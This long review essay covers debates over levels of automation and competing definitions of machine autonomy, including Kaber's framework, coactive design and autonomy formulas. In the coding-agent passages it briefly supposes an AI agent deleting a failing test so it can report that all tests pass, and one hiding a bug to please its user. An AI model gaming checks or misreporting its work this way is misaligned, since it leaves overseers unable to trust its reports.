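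Others who replied were more hopeful about data. *Automation and the Human Factors Race to Catch Up* (2018) agrees with Kaber's paper and calls for richer models, more complex laboratory studies and studies of people at work. It also suggests that mass data collection, which Price could hardly have foreseen in 1985, could help. Logs from millions of drives might show how often drivers take over and how well they do it. They would be less informative about systems that nobody has built yet, for which designers most need predictions.

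### Professionals in complex workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning's most serious objection concerns who took part in the experiments. In 14 of the 18 studies the participants were students. The results of the other four look quite different from the overall averages:

| Participants | Routine performance | Takeover performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task (2009) | −0.82 | No data | 0 |
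| Active-duty military personnel in futuristic scenarios (2007) | 0 | No data | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers (2005) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots (2001) | +1 | No data | No data |

The average for routine performance in these four studies is about +0.05, compared with +0.51 in the full set. Jamieson and Skraaning conclude that there is little evidence for a predictive model in complex work. They accept that the levels may predict how people perform on simple tasks, and suggest that removing the professionals would probably strengthen the overall correlations.

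Four studies can't show that the trade-off is absent, however. Only one measured takeovers, so they barely test the claim that more automation makes failures worse. A zero means only that a study found no significant difference, and it is hard to recruit enough professionals to detect one. Onnasch and colleagues had found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but a comparison with so few expert studies would probably miss all but a large difference. Wickens and colleagues later conceded that the lack of real operators in complex settings was an obvious drawback, and added that aviation accident reports often point to the same factors.

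Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with professionals, which they listed in their reply to Kaber and later published in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). According to Wickens and colleagues, they had not originally planned it as a test of the lumberjack effect but judged that its data could serve as one. Licensed operating crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator worked through realistic test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, both manually and with three degrees of automation provided by a computerized system. Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the lumberjack model, and the expected effects on workload and on performance when the automation failed did not appear.

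Wickens and colleagues published five objections to this study. The first is that the study tested a fault in the simulated plant, where a valve stuck open, while the computerized procedures kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the automation, so a proper test would have had the system suggest a wrong step or stop working. Similarly, an engine fire is a poor test of whether pilots can cope with a broken autopilot. A working aid may well help people handle a stuck valve, and the same people might still struggle if they lost the aid.

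The second objection concerns how situation awareness was measured. The crews answered questions about how important various plant parameters were at a given moment. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed, and that knowing it matters comes partly from general training. Their defense of the model depends heavily on this objection, because the rise in awareness is the only result that directly contradicts the model.

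They also complain that Jamieson and Skraaning discounted the crews' own ratings, which showed more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, as the model predicts. Such ratings can reflect people's expectations as well as their experience, but the crews were rating the problem at issue directly.

Two objections remain. The study had only eight crews in each ordering of the conditions, which may be too few to detect a difference. That could explain why it found no effect on failure performance, but it does less to explain why it found a rise in situation awareness. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it couldn't compare the two sides of the trade-off.

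In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and kept their skeptical conclusion. Both sides agree that more studies of this kind would help. The first objection seems strong enough that the nuclear study can't refute the lumberjack effect. But the study does count against the broader claim that a higher level of automation generally leaves people less aware and less able to deal with trouble. That claim is closer to what a plant designer would want to know about.

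### When the same level has different effects

Endsley defended the levels but gave them a smaller role. Alonso and de la Puente describe her reply to Kaber as a review of the benefits of levels. According to Kaber, she also argued for a model that covers a wider range of design factors. In her model of how people oversee autonomous systems, the level of automation is one variable among others, such as the interface. In her slides, *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, she adds that the level for a given task can change as needed.

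This answers the objection that levels leave too much out, but it also weakens the second premise. If the interface matters as well, a designer can't predict how people will perform from the level alone. Reliability matters too. In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley describes an "automation conundrum", in which adding autonomy and making it more reliable lowers people's situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over. So two systems at the same level may affect people differently if one fails every day and the other once in five years.

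People also differ in what they do with the attention that automation frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers' situation awareness was worse than in manual driving when they turned to other tasks. Highly automated driving gives them more opportunity to do so, because a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to watch the road. The loss therefore depends partly on whether drivers take up another task, which the level of automation permits but doesn't determine. In his reply to Kaber, Alex Kirlik similarly argues that designers of automated systems should study how people adapt to a system rather than how they are supposed to use it.

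Research on partly automated driving also suggests that the level of automation alone does not predict how people perform. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, did a meta-analysis because earlier studies disagreed. The studies differed on whether partial automation led to a poor level of workload or about the same workload as manual driving, and on whether drivers looked away from the road much more. They all concern one broad level of automation, so a designer who knew only the level would not know which result to expect, though differences in method could explain some of the disagreement.

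The effects of a level of automation can also change over years. Kaber describes a paradox in which drivers let the car handle minor hazards, lose practice, and become worse at the harder ones that the car still leaves to them. Suppose cars that can handle those harder hazards arrive in ten years, but drivers lose the skill in five. From year five to year ten, neither the car nor the driver handles them well, although the level of automation hasn't changed. An experiment in which students practice for a few hours is too short to measure this loss of skill.

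### From a prediction to a design

Even if the trade-off is real, a designer needs to know its size to choose a level. Suppose a higher level saves $2 of delay each time an air traffic tool resolves a conflict, and the tool fails once in every 1,000 conflicts. The higher level is worthwhile only if it adds less than about $2,000 to the cost of each failure. The meta-analysis suggests that both the saving and the extra cost exist, but because it pooled ranks, it can't show whether the extra cost is closer to $200 or $20,000.

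Some engineers have tried to use the levels and given up. In 2014 Greg Jamieson attended a workshop on automating oil and gas drilling, where Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil services company Schlumberger, presented both ten-level scales. A technical group on drilling automation had been reviewing them over its previous five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone in the room found the concept useful, and nobody did. When Jamieson asked him to confirm this, Chapman replied that the levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling automation.

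This account covers one group of engineers and comes from a critic of the levels. But the group had spent several meetings on the scales, so its members had some familiarity with what they were dismissing. It would help to know whether they found the predictions wrong or wanted something else, such as a way to specify software.

Kaber's counterexample was the SAE taxonomy, which the car industry had adopted. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the taxonomy is a simplified agreement among stakeholders that leaves out features such as automatic emergency braking, and that its success in practice is not yet known. Adoption also doesn't show that the levels predict how people perform. The SAE levels would be useful for stating who is supposed to watch the road even if they didn't predict whether that person does. Missy Cummings takes roughly this view of levels in general. By Kaber's account, she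 sees no use for them in design beyond classifying systems.

### Designing for interdependence

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues developed coactive design, an approach that starts from how the person and the machine depend on each other. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011) argued that earlier approaches, including function allocation and supervisory control, all used levels of autonomy to judge machines and to decide how to divide tasks. Johnson, Bradshaw and their colleagues wanted machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. Johnson and colleagues brought the approach into the debate in their reply to Kaber, where they proposed analyzing interdependence to decide what to automate.

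A designer who thinks in levels asks whether the air traffic tool should recommend a resolution, allow time for a veto before acting, or act at once, while one who thinks about interdependence asks what the controller and the tool need from each other to resolve the conflict. The controller may know that a pilot has just reported severe turbulence at the altitude the tool would assign, so the tool needs a way to receive that information. The controller needs to see which aircraft the tool is about to move, early enough to plan around it. A tool that acts at once but exchanges this information might work better than one that asks for approval and exchanges nothing.

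Two other replies to Kaber raise similar concerns. Neelam Naikar objects that levels describe who does what, but designers also need to know who *can* do what, so that people and machines can swap work as circumstances change. John Lee doubts that refining the single perspective of who does what will be enough for many systems, and proposes analyzing the network of people, machines and conditions around them.

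Jamieson and Skraaning also want alternatives but warn against replacing one narrow model with another. They write that teamwork and trust almost certainly affect how people work with automation, but that a designer who considers only one of these will miss other possibilities. In their work on highly automated nuclear plants, they found no useful guidance in research on levels for questions such as whether operators should deal with many small automated agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should talk to the agents privately or with the whole crew listening. An analysis of interdependence would at least raise such questions, though it might not answer them.

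*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), a review of 104 experiments and other empirical studies of people working with AI, offers some indirect support for the idea that coactive design predicts performance better than the levels do. It concludes that such teams work best when the interaction supports coordination, for example by helping people to form accurate expectations of the AI and to adjust how much they delegate. For robots in particular, it recommends designs that help people and machines coordinate over time instead of simply dividing functions between them. However, the review did not formally assess the quality of the studies. Its conclusion also covers many ways of supporting coordination, so it isn't a test of coactive design as a method.

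Kaber notes that coactive design also requires data on what each agent can do and on the planned flow of work, which a team may not have when it is still deciding what to build. In 2019 he proposed that designers start with the original levels to identify feasible divisions of work, and use Wickens's degrees of automation to consider what happens when the automation fails. They would use coactive design once they had a more detailed plan, and again to refine a prototype.

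Jamieson and Skraaning might accept part of this, since they too suggest that the levels can help early on but stop working after the conceptual phase. They differ from Kaber on detailed design, where he would still use levels, in his more descriptive form, and base predictions on data from earlier systems or on benchmarks. That could work for the next model of an airliner or a car, but the designers of a new kind of machine have no earlier system to take the data from.

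## Kaber's distinction between automated and autonomous agents

In *A conceptual framework of autonomous and automated agents*, Kaber (2018) argues that researchers have confused automation with autonomy, and have then criticized theories of automation for failing to account for machines that decide for themselves what to do. He thinks this criticism is misdirected, and he traces the confusion back to earlier human factors research.

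Levels of automation, which Kaber defended in a separate position paper that year, illustrate the point. They rank ways to divide an assigned task, so they can leave out who sets the machine's goals without being wrong. The same omission would be serious in a theory of autonomy.

Kaber also thinks the confusion gives people the wrong expectations of a design. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* gives an example. The US road safety agency once had five levels of vehicle automation, and a 2014 opinion survey showed the public an adapted version that used terms such as "autonomous vehicles" instead of "automation". The paper also cites a 2018 survey of 1,567 car owners, in which more than 70 percent believed they could already buy a car that drove itself. The word "autonomous" may have contributed to this belief, but the figure alone doesn't distinguish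 its effect from that of advertising or news coverage.

### Three requirements

Over the course of the paper, Kaber revises his definition of autonomy into one that engineers can use, with three requirements. The agent must be viable, meaning it can keep functioning in the context where it has to work. It must govern itself in forming goals and filling roles, and it must perform its defined tasks independently, without outside help. An automated agent, by contrast, performs functions that people assign to it and depends on people or a prepared setting to do so.

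Scali and Macredie, in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, draw on Kaber's paper and take viability to mean that an agent can survive in its environment. They add that such a requirement is meaningful only in a specific context. A robot lawnmower with poor seals might be viable in Arizona but not in Scotland. The context also includes anything that can change without the agent acting, such as machine breakdowns and varying supplies in a chemical plant, or traffic, weather and mechanical faults for an unmanned vehicle.

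An agent can meet any one of the requirements and fail the other two. A bomb disposal robot might keep working in mud and rubble while a soldier steers it and chooses everything it does. It is viable, but it doesn't govern itself or do its task independently. The lawnmower might cut the whole lawn without help, which makes it independent in that task. But it isn't viable in a wet garden if rain ruins its motor within a month, and it doesn't govern itself, because the owner decided that the grass should be short.

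Lyons and colleagues describe a warehouse cart that might be highly autonomous in choosing goals and planning where to put the inventory, which makes it a useful example of self-governance. If loose packaging jammed its wheels every hour and it needed a worker to lift each box, the cart would still choose its own goals, but it would be neither viable nor independent.

Viability and independence are easy to confuse, since a machine that breaks down usually needs help. The lawnmower is independent because it does each mow by itself, but it is not viable, since it can't last where it has to work.

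### From the definition to two conclusions

In *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation*, a review of AI agents in industry, Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues (2026) stress that Kaber does not treat autonomy as a higher level of automation. By their account, he applies this distinction by examining the demands a system places on its environment, on the people who work with it and on task protocols. A factory welding robot makes all of these demands, because someone has to clamp each part in exactly the right position, technicians have to clear faults, and the work has to follow a fixed sequence.

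Kaber concludes that the demands automated agents make should be absent from the design of autonomous agents. He also concludes that the design of automated systems is always "automation-centric", even when designers do their best to center it on people. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An automated agent works only if people, the task and the environment meet its demands.
2. An autonomous agent is viable in its context, governs itself and performs its defined tasks independently.
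3. An agent that still makes an automated agent's demands fails at least one of these requirements.
4. Therefore, these demands should be absent from the design of autonomous agents.
5. The designers of an automated system have to make sure that someone or something meets its demands, or it won't work.
6. Human-centered design can make the demands easier to meet, but it can't remove them all.
7. Therefore, the design of automated systems is always automation-centric.

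Kaber's abstract states 2, 4 and 7 explicitly. The other steps are the most natural way to connect them.

Premise 3 is true almost by definition if "demands" has a narrow meaning. The welding robot's demands count against its viability, its self-governance and its independence. But every agent makes some demands. A surgeon needs a schedule, good light and an assistant to pass instruments, and nobody thinks this makes surgeons less than autonomous. So the conclusion in 4 must concern only the demands characteristic of automated agents, which someone then has to specify.

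Writers who apply the idea to cars don't always make this distinction. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* counts the road, the weather, the infrastructure and other road users among the things an "autonomous" car depends on, but human drivers depend on all of these too. A more useful test would be whether someone has prepared the setting for the machine. An airport has to build an enclosed track for its shuttle, whereas an ordinary street exists anyway. This test would also stop a designer from making a machine "viable" simply by choosing a very easy context for it.

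The word "always" in Kaber's other conclusion seems too strong, or else not very informative. Altitude hold is a good example for him, because even if the designer puts the key within easy reach and makes the display clear, the pilot still has to know what the mode does and watch for failures. But a household thermostat requires little more than choosing a temperature and perhaps changing a battery every few years. Its designers probably think much more about the occupants' comfort than about what the occupants must do for the thermostat. If those few tasks are enough to make its design automation-centric, then the conclusion is true of almost any tool. A stronger claim would be that, in complex systems, the machine's demands end up shaping people's jobs whatever the designers intended. Bainbridge thought something like this about process plants, but establishing it requires evidence from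 real design projects.

Kaber also identifies error and failure modes and presents a matrix of design constraints that determines the possible applications of each type of agent. His abstract does not list the failure modes or the constraints. The three requirements cannot replace the matrix, because they define an autonomous agent but do not determine which jobs call for one.

### Five machines

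Here is how five machines do if an agent's goals have to be its own:

| Agent | Viable? | Self-governing? | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autopilot holding an altitude | Yes, in normal flight | No | Depends on how one defines the task |
| Planetary rover | Yes | No, though it chooses its path | Between waypoints |
| Robotaxi with remote helpers | Yes, in its service area | No | Not when it needs a helper |
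| AI coding agent | Depends on whether it must support itself | No, though it sets itself smaller goals | On some tasks |

A thermostat can hold the temperature of an ordinary house for years without help, but it is not self-governing, because other people chose both the temperature and the rule for reaching it. *Autonomous Systems* (2018) also classifies the thermostat as automated but not autonomous, because an explicit controller makes its decisions for a fixed set of goals.

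Some engineers use "autonomy" differently. According to Robotics Through Science Fiction, a robotics website, engineering has used the word since the days of the fly-ball governor, a spinning device that controlled steam engines without human intervention. By that standard, a thermostat is autonomous. The site adds that the governor was "not politically autonomous", and Kaber's self-governance is closer to this political sense. Kaber seems right not to call a thermostat autonomous, because a word that covers thermostats wouldn't exclude much. But a thermostat makes almost no demands on anyone and is still automated, so removing an automated agent's demands is not enough to make it autonomous.

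An autopilot in altitude hold doesn't choose the altitude or decide when to engage. Lyons and colleagues say that automation lacks the authority to decide the contexts and conditions in which it operates, because a designer or operator fixes these in advance. They say this is also true of adaptive automation, such as a tool that detects an operator's high workload and steps in to help. Someone has already set both the threshold and the response, even though the tool appears to decide for itself when to act.

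Whether the autopilot is independent depends on how the task is defined. It needs no help to hold 10,000 feet, but if the task is to keep the aircraft safely at that altitude, it relies on a crew to notice and correct its failures. Classifying it as automated is plausible either way, since pilots treat it as part of the aircraft's controls.

Of the five, the Perseverance rover is the most plausibly viable, since it has kept working for years with nobody there to repair it. It also drives independently between waypoints. But people choose its destinations, so it isn't independent in the larger task of exploring Mars, and it isn't self-governing if choosing a path around a rock doesn't count as forming a goal.

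This verdict is harder to accept because it puts the rover in the same category as the thermostat, although only the rover has to cope with surroundings its designers couldn't specify. *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems* (2016) defines a system as autonomous if it can achieve a given goal without human input while obeying the rules that constrain it, and requires such systems to act intelligently in uncertain and unanticipated environments. Its example is a tractor that tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences, but doesn't have to decide that the field needs tilling. Perseverance would meet this definition between waypoints, and the thermostat would not.

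Suppose the robotaxi drives around a city by itself but asks a remote helper what to do when a fire engine blocks the street. It fails independence at that moment, because it can't finish the trip without help. It also fails self-governance. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* argues that a car will probably never set its own goals, since it has to take its passengers from one place to another.

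It is plausible that a taxi isn't independent if it needs help on every trip, but less so if it needs help once in 10,000 trips, since human taxi drivers call their dispatchers too. Kaber's abstract sets no threshold. The company could also define the task as "drive, and ask for advice when stuck", and the taxi would then count as independent. Robotics Through Science Fiction mentions an intermediate case called "shared autonomy", a term often used for cars whose owners choose the destination and step in from time to time. This case doesn't clearly fit either of Kaber's two categories.

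In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck pulling out into a street collided with a shuttle that its maker, Navya, described as 100 percent autonomous. City officials said the shuttle had done what it was supposed to do, because its sensors registered the truck and it stopped. *Although Autonomous Cars Are Not Yet Manufactured, Their Acceptance Already Is* argues that an autonomous shuttle could have stopped earlier or tried to avoid the truck. According to the paper, the shuttle was slowing down but had not decided to stop completely, and the safety operator on board eventually pressed the emergency button.

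The paper generalizes from such cases that a vehicle that needs monitoring is not independent or viable. This is reasonable if the vehicle does need monitoring, but a cautious regulator or company may put an operator in a vehicle that would manage without one, so the operator's presence is weak evidence that the vehicle needs one. In Las Vegas the operator did step in, which is better evidence, although one incident can't show how often the shuttle needed help. The complaint that the shuttle should have avoided the truck is about competence, since a human driver who hit the truck would be a worse driver but no less autonomous.

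An AI coding agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes a request such as "fix this bug", edits the code, runs the tests and tries again if they fail. It may fix a small bug without any help, which makes it independent in that task. It is less independent if a programmer has to approve every change, but the reason may be company policy rather than a limitation of the agent. Scali and Macredie observe that when people have time to vet an agent's decisions, it loses its autonomy in decision-making and works as an advisor. The same coding agent could therefore act independently during an outage, when nobody has time to review its changes, and work as an advisor afterwards, with no change to its software.

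Viability is harder to apply here. The agent runs well enough on its servers, but someone else pays for them. In the blog post *Much Ado About Autonomy*, robotwave reports that people on some projects ask how an agent might earn enough to pay for its own computing. That would be a very demanding test of viability, since Perseverance has never earned anything and is no less viable on Mars. If viability only means continuing to function in a given setting, the coding agent can pass, though unlike the rover, it relies on people for a steady supply of power.

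In robotwave's view, the agent does not govern itself, because only a human can define the goal, the customer, the success criteria and the boundaries, so the agent's activity always starts from a prompt. The agent does set itself smaller goals along the way, such as reproducing the bug before trying to fix it. It may also set bad ones, such as deleting a failing test so that it can report that all the tests pass. Nobody told it to do this, so in one sense it governed itself. But Kaber requires an autonomous agent to fill a role as well as form goals, and a programmer's role does not include hiding bugs. The agent would also fall short of the standard in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, under which an autonomous system should detect when its goals conflict with the rules that govern it and "fail" gracefully, which here would mean reporting that the test still fails.

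### Whether any machine has goals of its own

All five machines fail the self-governance criterion if their goals must originate with them. Few engineered systems would pass, since people usually build a machine for a purpose they already have. This is the strongest objection to Kaber's framework, because a distinction can't help anyone sort real machines if they all fall on one side of it.

Several writers accept that no fully autonomous agents exist yet. *Autonomous Industrial Management via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that, on a strict interpretation, truly autonomous systems do not yet exist. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that fully autonomous AI agents are not yet in operation, although taxonomies include them. Henkel and colleagues cite work which found that industrial agents mostly assist people or carry out set tasks, and that agents which form their own goals are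 more of a vision than an established practice. Only 9.1 percent of the 88 publications they reviewed had evidence oriented towards deployment. Their definition of an industrial agent requires only autonomous action "to meet its specified design objectives", so an agent whose goals were set by someone else can meet it.

Even if no existing machine counts as autonomous, the category could still be useful. It would give engineers a goal, and it would give Navya a reason not to describe its shuttle as 100 percent autonomous. But it would undermine Kaber's diagnosis. If every existing machine is automated, theories of automation should describe all of them, including Mars rovers and coding agents, and it would be fair to criticize levels of automation for explaining little about a rover. Kaber could reply that the critics had future machines in mind. That may be true of some of them, but a designer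 choosing a theory today still needs one that works for rovers.

It's also unclear why anyone would want to build an agent that passes the strict test. A taxi that chose its own destination would be useless to its passengers. People rarely choose all their own goals either. An airline tells its pilots where to fly, but the pilots decide whether to go around a storm, and they can refuse to take off.

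A looser reading would let an agent form its own goals within a role that people have given it. Lyons and colleagues suggest something similar for teams of people and machines. They think it may be inappropriate to expect such a team to evaluate goals broadly, because the organization sets the team's overall objectives. They suggest that the team should instead consider nearer goals that fit within the organization's.

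The verdicts are more plausible on this reading. The warehouse cart governs itself, and so does the coding agent, as long as its smaller goals serve the request. The thermostat and the autopilot still do not govern themselves, because their designers and users have left them no goals to form. The rover is somewhere in between, since it mostly chooses how to reach a point, not which point to reach.

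Kaber's wording gives some support to the looser reading. Other people usually define a role, so an agent that has to fill one can't be free to pursue anything it likes. He also wanted a definition with "utility for engineering", and a definition that no engineered system could meet would have little. But writers who use his framework tend to read it strictly. Scali and Macredie say that autonomous agents must be "self-directed", meaning that they set their own goals and make their own plans. The paper on car terminology concludes that no autonomous cars exist.

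The looser reading also needs a rule for what counts as a goal. Suppose a thermostat learns when its owners get up and starts the heating at 6:10 so that the kitchen is warm by 7:00. This serves the owners' goal of a warm kitchen, just as reproducing a bug serves a programmer's goal of fixing it. Most people would probably call starting the heating at 6:10 a calculation and reproducing the bug a goal, but the difference looks like one of degree. If so, Kaber's two categories may be the ends of a scale.

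### The framework in Kaber's 2026 talk

Kaber restates the framework in the abstract of his talk on unmanned systems for the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. He still requires viability and independence, but self-governance now covers only "goal formulation" and no longer includes filling roles. He may have cut the phrase to save space. If the new wording is taken literally, though, the coding agent that deletes a failing test comes closer to being autonomous, because it no longer has to do what its role calls for. The change also removes some of the support for the looser reading of self-governance.

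Both conclusions remain in the talk, where Kaber now describes them as the main findings of the research. They are unusual findings, since one is about what a design *should* leave out, and both seem to rest more on definitions than on data. But the talk suggests how researchers could connect them to data. Kaber refers to earlier work in which researchers surveyed which features of unmanned systems impose demands on operators and built models to predict how a design affects workload. Kaber puts "workload" in brackets after "demands". If workload is what matters, an experimenter could measure how far a design has removed the demands on people, though not the demands on the task or the environment.

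However, workload won't fall to zero when a machine works closely with people. The talk also covers human-autonomy teaming, and a good teammate takes up attention even when it needs no help. Scali and Macredie say that an agent in such a team has to make people aware of its goals, actions and reasoning, and that people can take in only a limited amount. Suppose one drone operator spends an hour rescuing a drone that keeps getting stuck, and another spends the hour discussing the route with a drone that never does. They might report the same workload, but only the first operator's is the kind Kaber wants to remove. The experimenter would have to record what each operator was doing as well as how hard it was.

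## Other definitions of autonomy and the case against a sharp line

On a strict reading of Kaber's three requirements, every existing machine is automated, not autonomous. Other researchers define autonomy so that some machines qualify, and a few doubt that automated and autonomous machines differ in kind. One definition counts a thermostat as autonomous at its own small task, while another doesn't count any machine as autonomous at anything.

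### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Matthew Johnson and their colleagues define autonomy by two properties, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. *Autonomy Reconsidered*, by Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, quotes their definition of self-sufficiency as "the capability of an entity to take care of itself" and of self-directedness as "freedom from outside control". In *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues (2022) instead call an agent self-sufficient if it can do a task without outside help, and self-directed if it can choose its own goals.

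The two versions classify ordinary machines differently. A robot vacuum cleaner may clean the living room without anyone steering or helping it, but still need someone to maintain it by emptying its bin and untangling its brushes. It also didn't choose to clean.

Kaber's terms are clearer here, because he treats viability and independence as separate requirements.

The larger disagreement is about whether a machine can be autonomous at one task and not at another. Johnson and colleagues hold that a thermostat, though very simple automation, is both self-sufficient and self-directed in its limited task. Kaber would have to deny that the thermostat governs itself. He could add that "autonomous for its task" is too easy a standard, since a designer can always narrow the task until the machine meets it.

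Goodrich and colleagues try to explain what is odd about the thermostat by measuring two things. A robot's behavior potential is the set of all the courses of events that its program can produce within a time limit, from any starting point. Its success potential is the part of that set that reaches the goal. They define fulfillment as the size of the second divided by the size of the first:

fulfillment = success potential ÷ behavior potential

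If a robot can produce 200 equally weighted courses of events and 150 of them reach the goal, its fulfillment is 0.75. A thermostat with a strong enough air conditioner and enough time always succeeds without help, so its fulfillment is 1, but its behavior potential is tiny because it can't do much.

Fulfillment depends on a robot's body and surroundings as well as its program. In one simulation, a robot had to cross a grid with narrow passages, but it moved in an unintended direction 60 percent of the time. Its best strategy near the start was to keep returning to the same square, because it was too likely to hit a wall in the passages. Fulfillment was high in another simulation where the robot moved as intended 90 percent of the time, though that simulation also gave it more time and gave more weight to distant rewards.

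Neither measure reflects self-governance, because Goodrich and colleagues include the goal in the task description before they measure anything. A robot with a fulfillment of 1 could still have had no influence over its purpose.

Frasheri and colleagues describe a scheme by Thekkilakattil and Dodig-Crnkovic that uses the two properties as successive steps. The scheme, intended as a way to assign accountability, distinguishes four kinds of system. Cruise control is automatic, and an automatic gearbox is semi-automatic. A system that carries out a predetermined task by itself is semi-autonomous, and only a system that chooses its own goals is autonomous. Kaber could adopt this scheme without giving up anything important, and he would no longer have to put the Mars rover in the same category as the thermostat.

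### Autonomy from someone in particular

Cristiano Castelfranchi treats autonomy as a relation. As Frasheri and colleagues summarize his view, an agent that depends on another agent to complete a task is not autonomous from that agent for that task, though it may be for other tasks. Castelfranchi also recognizes autonomy from the environment.

Suppose a hospital robot that delivers medicines finds the wards by itself but needs a pharmacist to load it and a porter to hold the elevator. It is autonomous from the porter in finding its way but not in changing floors, and it isn't autonomous from the pharmacist in loading. Whether the robot is autonomous therefore depends on which person and which task are meant. Listing them helps the hospital work out who has to be on duty overnight.

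Kaber's framework conflicts with the relational view less than it seems to. His account of the demands that an automated agent makes on people, tasks and the environment would produce a similar list of dependencies, and whether the agent meets his definition of autonomy then depends on whether anything still on the list matters. The relational view avoids deciding what matters, but it gives designers no category of autonomous agents to aim at, since every agent depends on someone for something.

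Henry Hexmoor also calls autonomy a social notion, but in a quite different sense. Goodrich and colleagues quote him as saying that a device is autonomous when it "faithfully carries preferences and performs actions accordingly". By this standard, an AI coding agent that hides a bug to please its user is less autonomous than one that fixes it. This is a strange use of the word, though it may match what a machine's owner wants, which is to be able to leave it alone. Kaber's requirement that an agent fill its role overlaps with this definition, but he also requires the agent to form goals, while Hexmoor's device only has to carry out someone else's.

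### Goals that come from motivations

Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, give the definition closest to Kaber's self-governance. They work it out in a formal language for specifying software, and build it up in four steps:

1. An entity is anything with attributes, such as being blue or heavy.
2. An object is an entity that can also act on its environment.
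3. An agent is an object with at least one goal, which may be someone else's.
4. An autonomous agent is an agent with at least one motivation.

Under the third step, many things count as agents. A cup, for example, is an agent while it stores tea for someone, and goes back to being an object when nobody has a use for it.

The line falls at the fourth step. A goal is a state of affairs to bring about, such as a tire being on a car. A motivation is a desire or preference that can produce goals but doesn't itself describe a state of affairs. Greed, for example, may produce the goal of robbing a bank. Luck and d'Inverno use motivations to avoid an infinite regress. If every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end, so some agents must generate their own.

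They illustrate this with a robot that fits tires on a production line and has motivations they call achievement, hunger and self-preservation. Achievement normally leads it to fit tires. When its power runs low, hunger may replace that goal with recharging, and if it has worked so long that it might overheat, self-preservation may make it pause. They count the robot as autonomous because it generates these goals itself in response to its situation.

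People don't choose to get hungry, yet their decision to have lunch is still their own. Likewise, the fact that designers imposed a robot's motivations doesn't show that its decisions belong to someone else. If Kaber allows self-governance within a role, he could accept the tire-fitting robot as self-governing. Otherwise, he needs to explain why agents must originate their own goals when they never originate the drives behind them.

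A better objection is that the robot's "hunger" might be a single line of code that sends it to the charger when the battery falls below some threshold. The robot would then be no different from adaptive automation, and a thermostat could equally have a motivation called comfort. Luck and d'Inverno's definition doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't specify how a motivation has to work. They also concede that the difference between a goal and a motivation depends on how one models the environment. "Having more money than anyone else" is a goal if the model can represent it as a state of affairs, and a motivation otherwise. Whether a machine is autonomous could therefore depend on how someone describes it.

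Requiring an autonomous agent to have several motivations that can conflict would probably help distinguish it from an automated one. Unlike a thermostat, the tire-fitting robot has to trade off work against its battery and its temperature.

Luck and d'Inverno conclude that an autonomous agent helps others only when this serves its own motivations, so nobody can guarantee that it will cooperate or tell the truth. A designer can guarantee helpfulness only in an agent that isn't autonomous in their sense. Hexmoor's faithful device would therefore not count as autonomous under their definition, or at least nobody could guarantee that it would stay faithful.

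### A formula for autonomy

Beernaert, Bayrak and colleagues (2018), in *Framing the Concept of Autonomy in System Design*, replace the line with a number between 0 and 1. They hold that autonomy depends on how independently a system does its task and how complex the task is:

α = I × (1 − e^(−C/λ))

Here α is autonomy and I is independence, the share of interactions in the task that the system initiates. C is the complexity of the task, and λ is a benchmark for the most complex task that current technology can achieve. If the task has no complexity, the bracket is 0 and so is the system's autonomy. As complexity rises, the bracket approaches 1 without reaching it, so no system is fully autonomous.

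Their worked example is a capsule coffee machine. They weight each interaction by its length in seconds. The machine initiates 90 seconds of interactions, such as heating the water, and the user initiates 35, such as fetching a cup. The machine's independence is therefore 90/125, or 72 percent. They judge its task fairly simple and give it a complexity of 0.5, with λ set to 1. The machine's autonomy is then 0.72 × (1 − e^(−0.5)), or 28.3 percent.

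They consider two improvements. The machine could fetch its own capsule and cup, or it could observe the user and choose a suitable coffee:

| Version | Independence | Complexity | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 72.0% | 0.5 | 28.3% |
| Fetches its own capsule and cup | 98.2% | 0.5 | 38.6% |
| Chooses the coffee | 72.0% | 1 | 45.5% |
| Does both | 98.2% | 1 | 62.1% |

The two changes together add 33.8 percentage points, more than the 27.5 they add separately, because the formula multiplies the two factors.

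Under the formula, automation is a kind of autonomy, whereas Kaber treats the two as distinct. A machine that labels bottles the same way every time is fully automated, and it would become more autonomous if it could also pick out the bottles with crooked labels. A machine can also lose autonomy without changing. Beernaert and colleagues say that the first washing machines to run by themselves were more autonomous in their day than they would be now, because people's standard for what counts as a complex task has risen. If λ doubled, the improved coffee machine's autonomy would fall from 62.1 to 38.6 percent.

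They admit that the complexity scores are subjective, and a small difference in scoring can change the result a lot. Giving the original machine a score of 1 instead of 0.5 would raise its result to 45.5 percent, the same gain as from teaching it to choose the coffee. Their definition of complexity as the number of ways to do a task also ignores uncertainty, which they say a complete measure would need to include.

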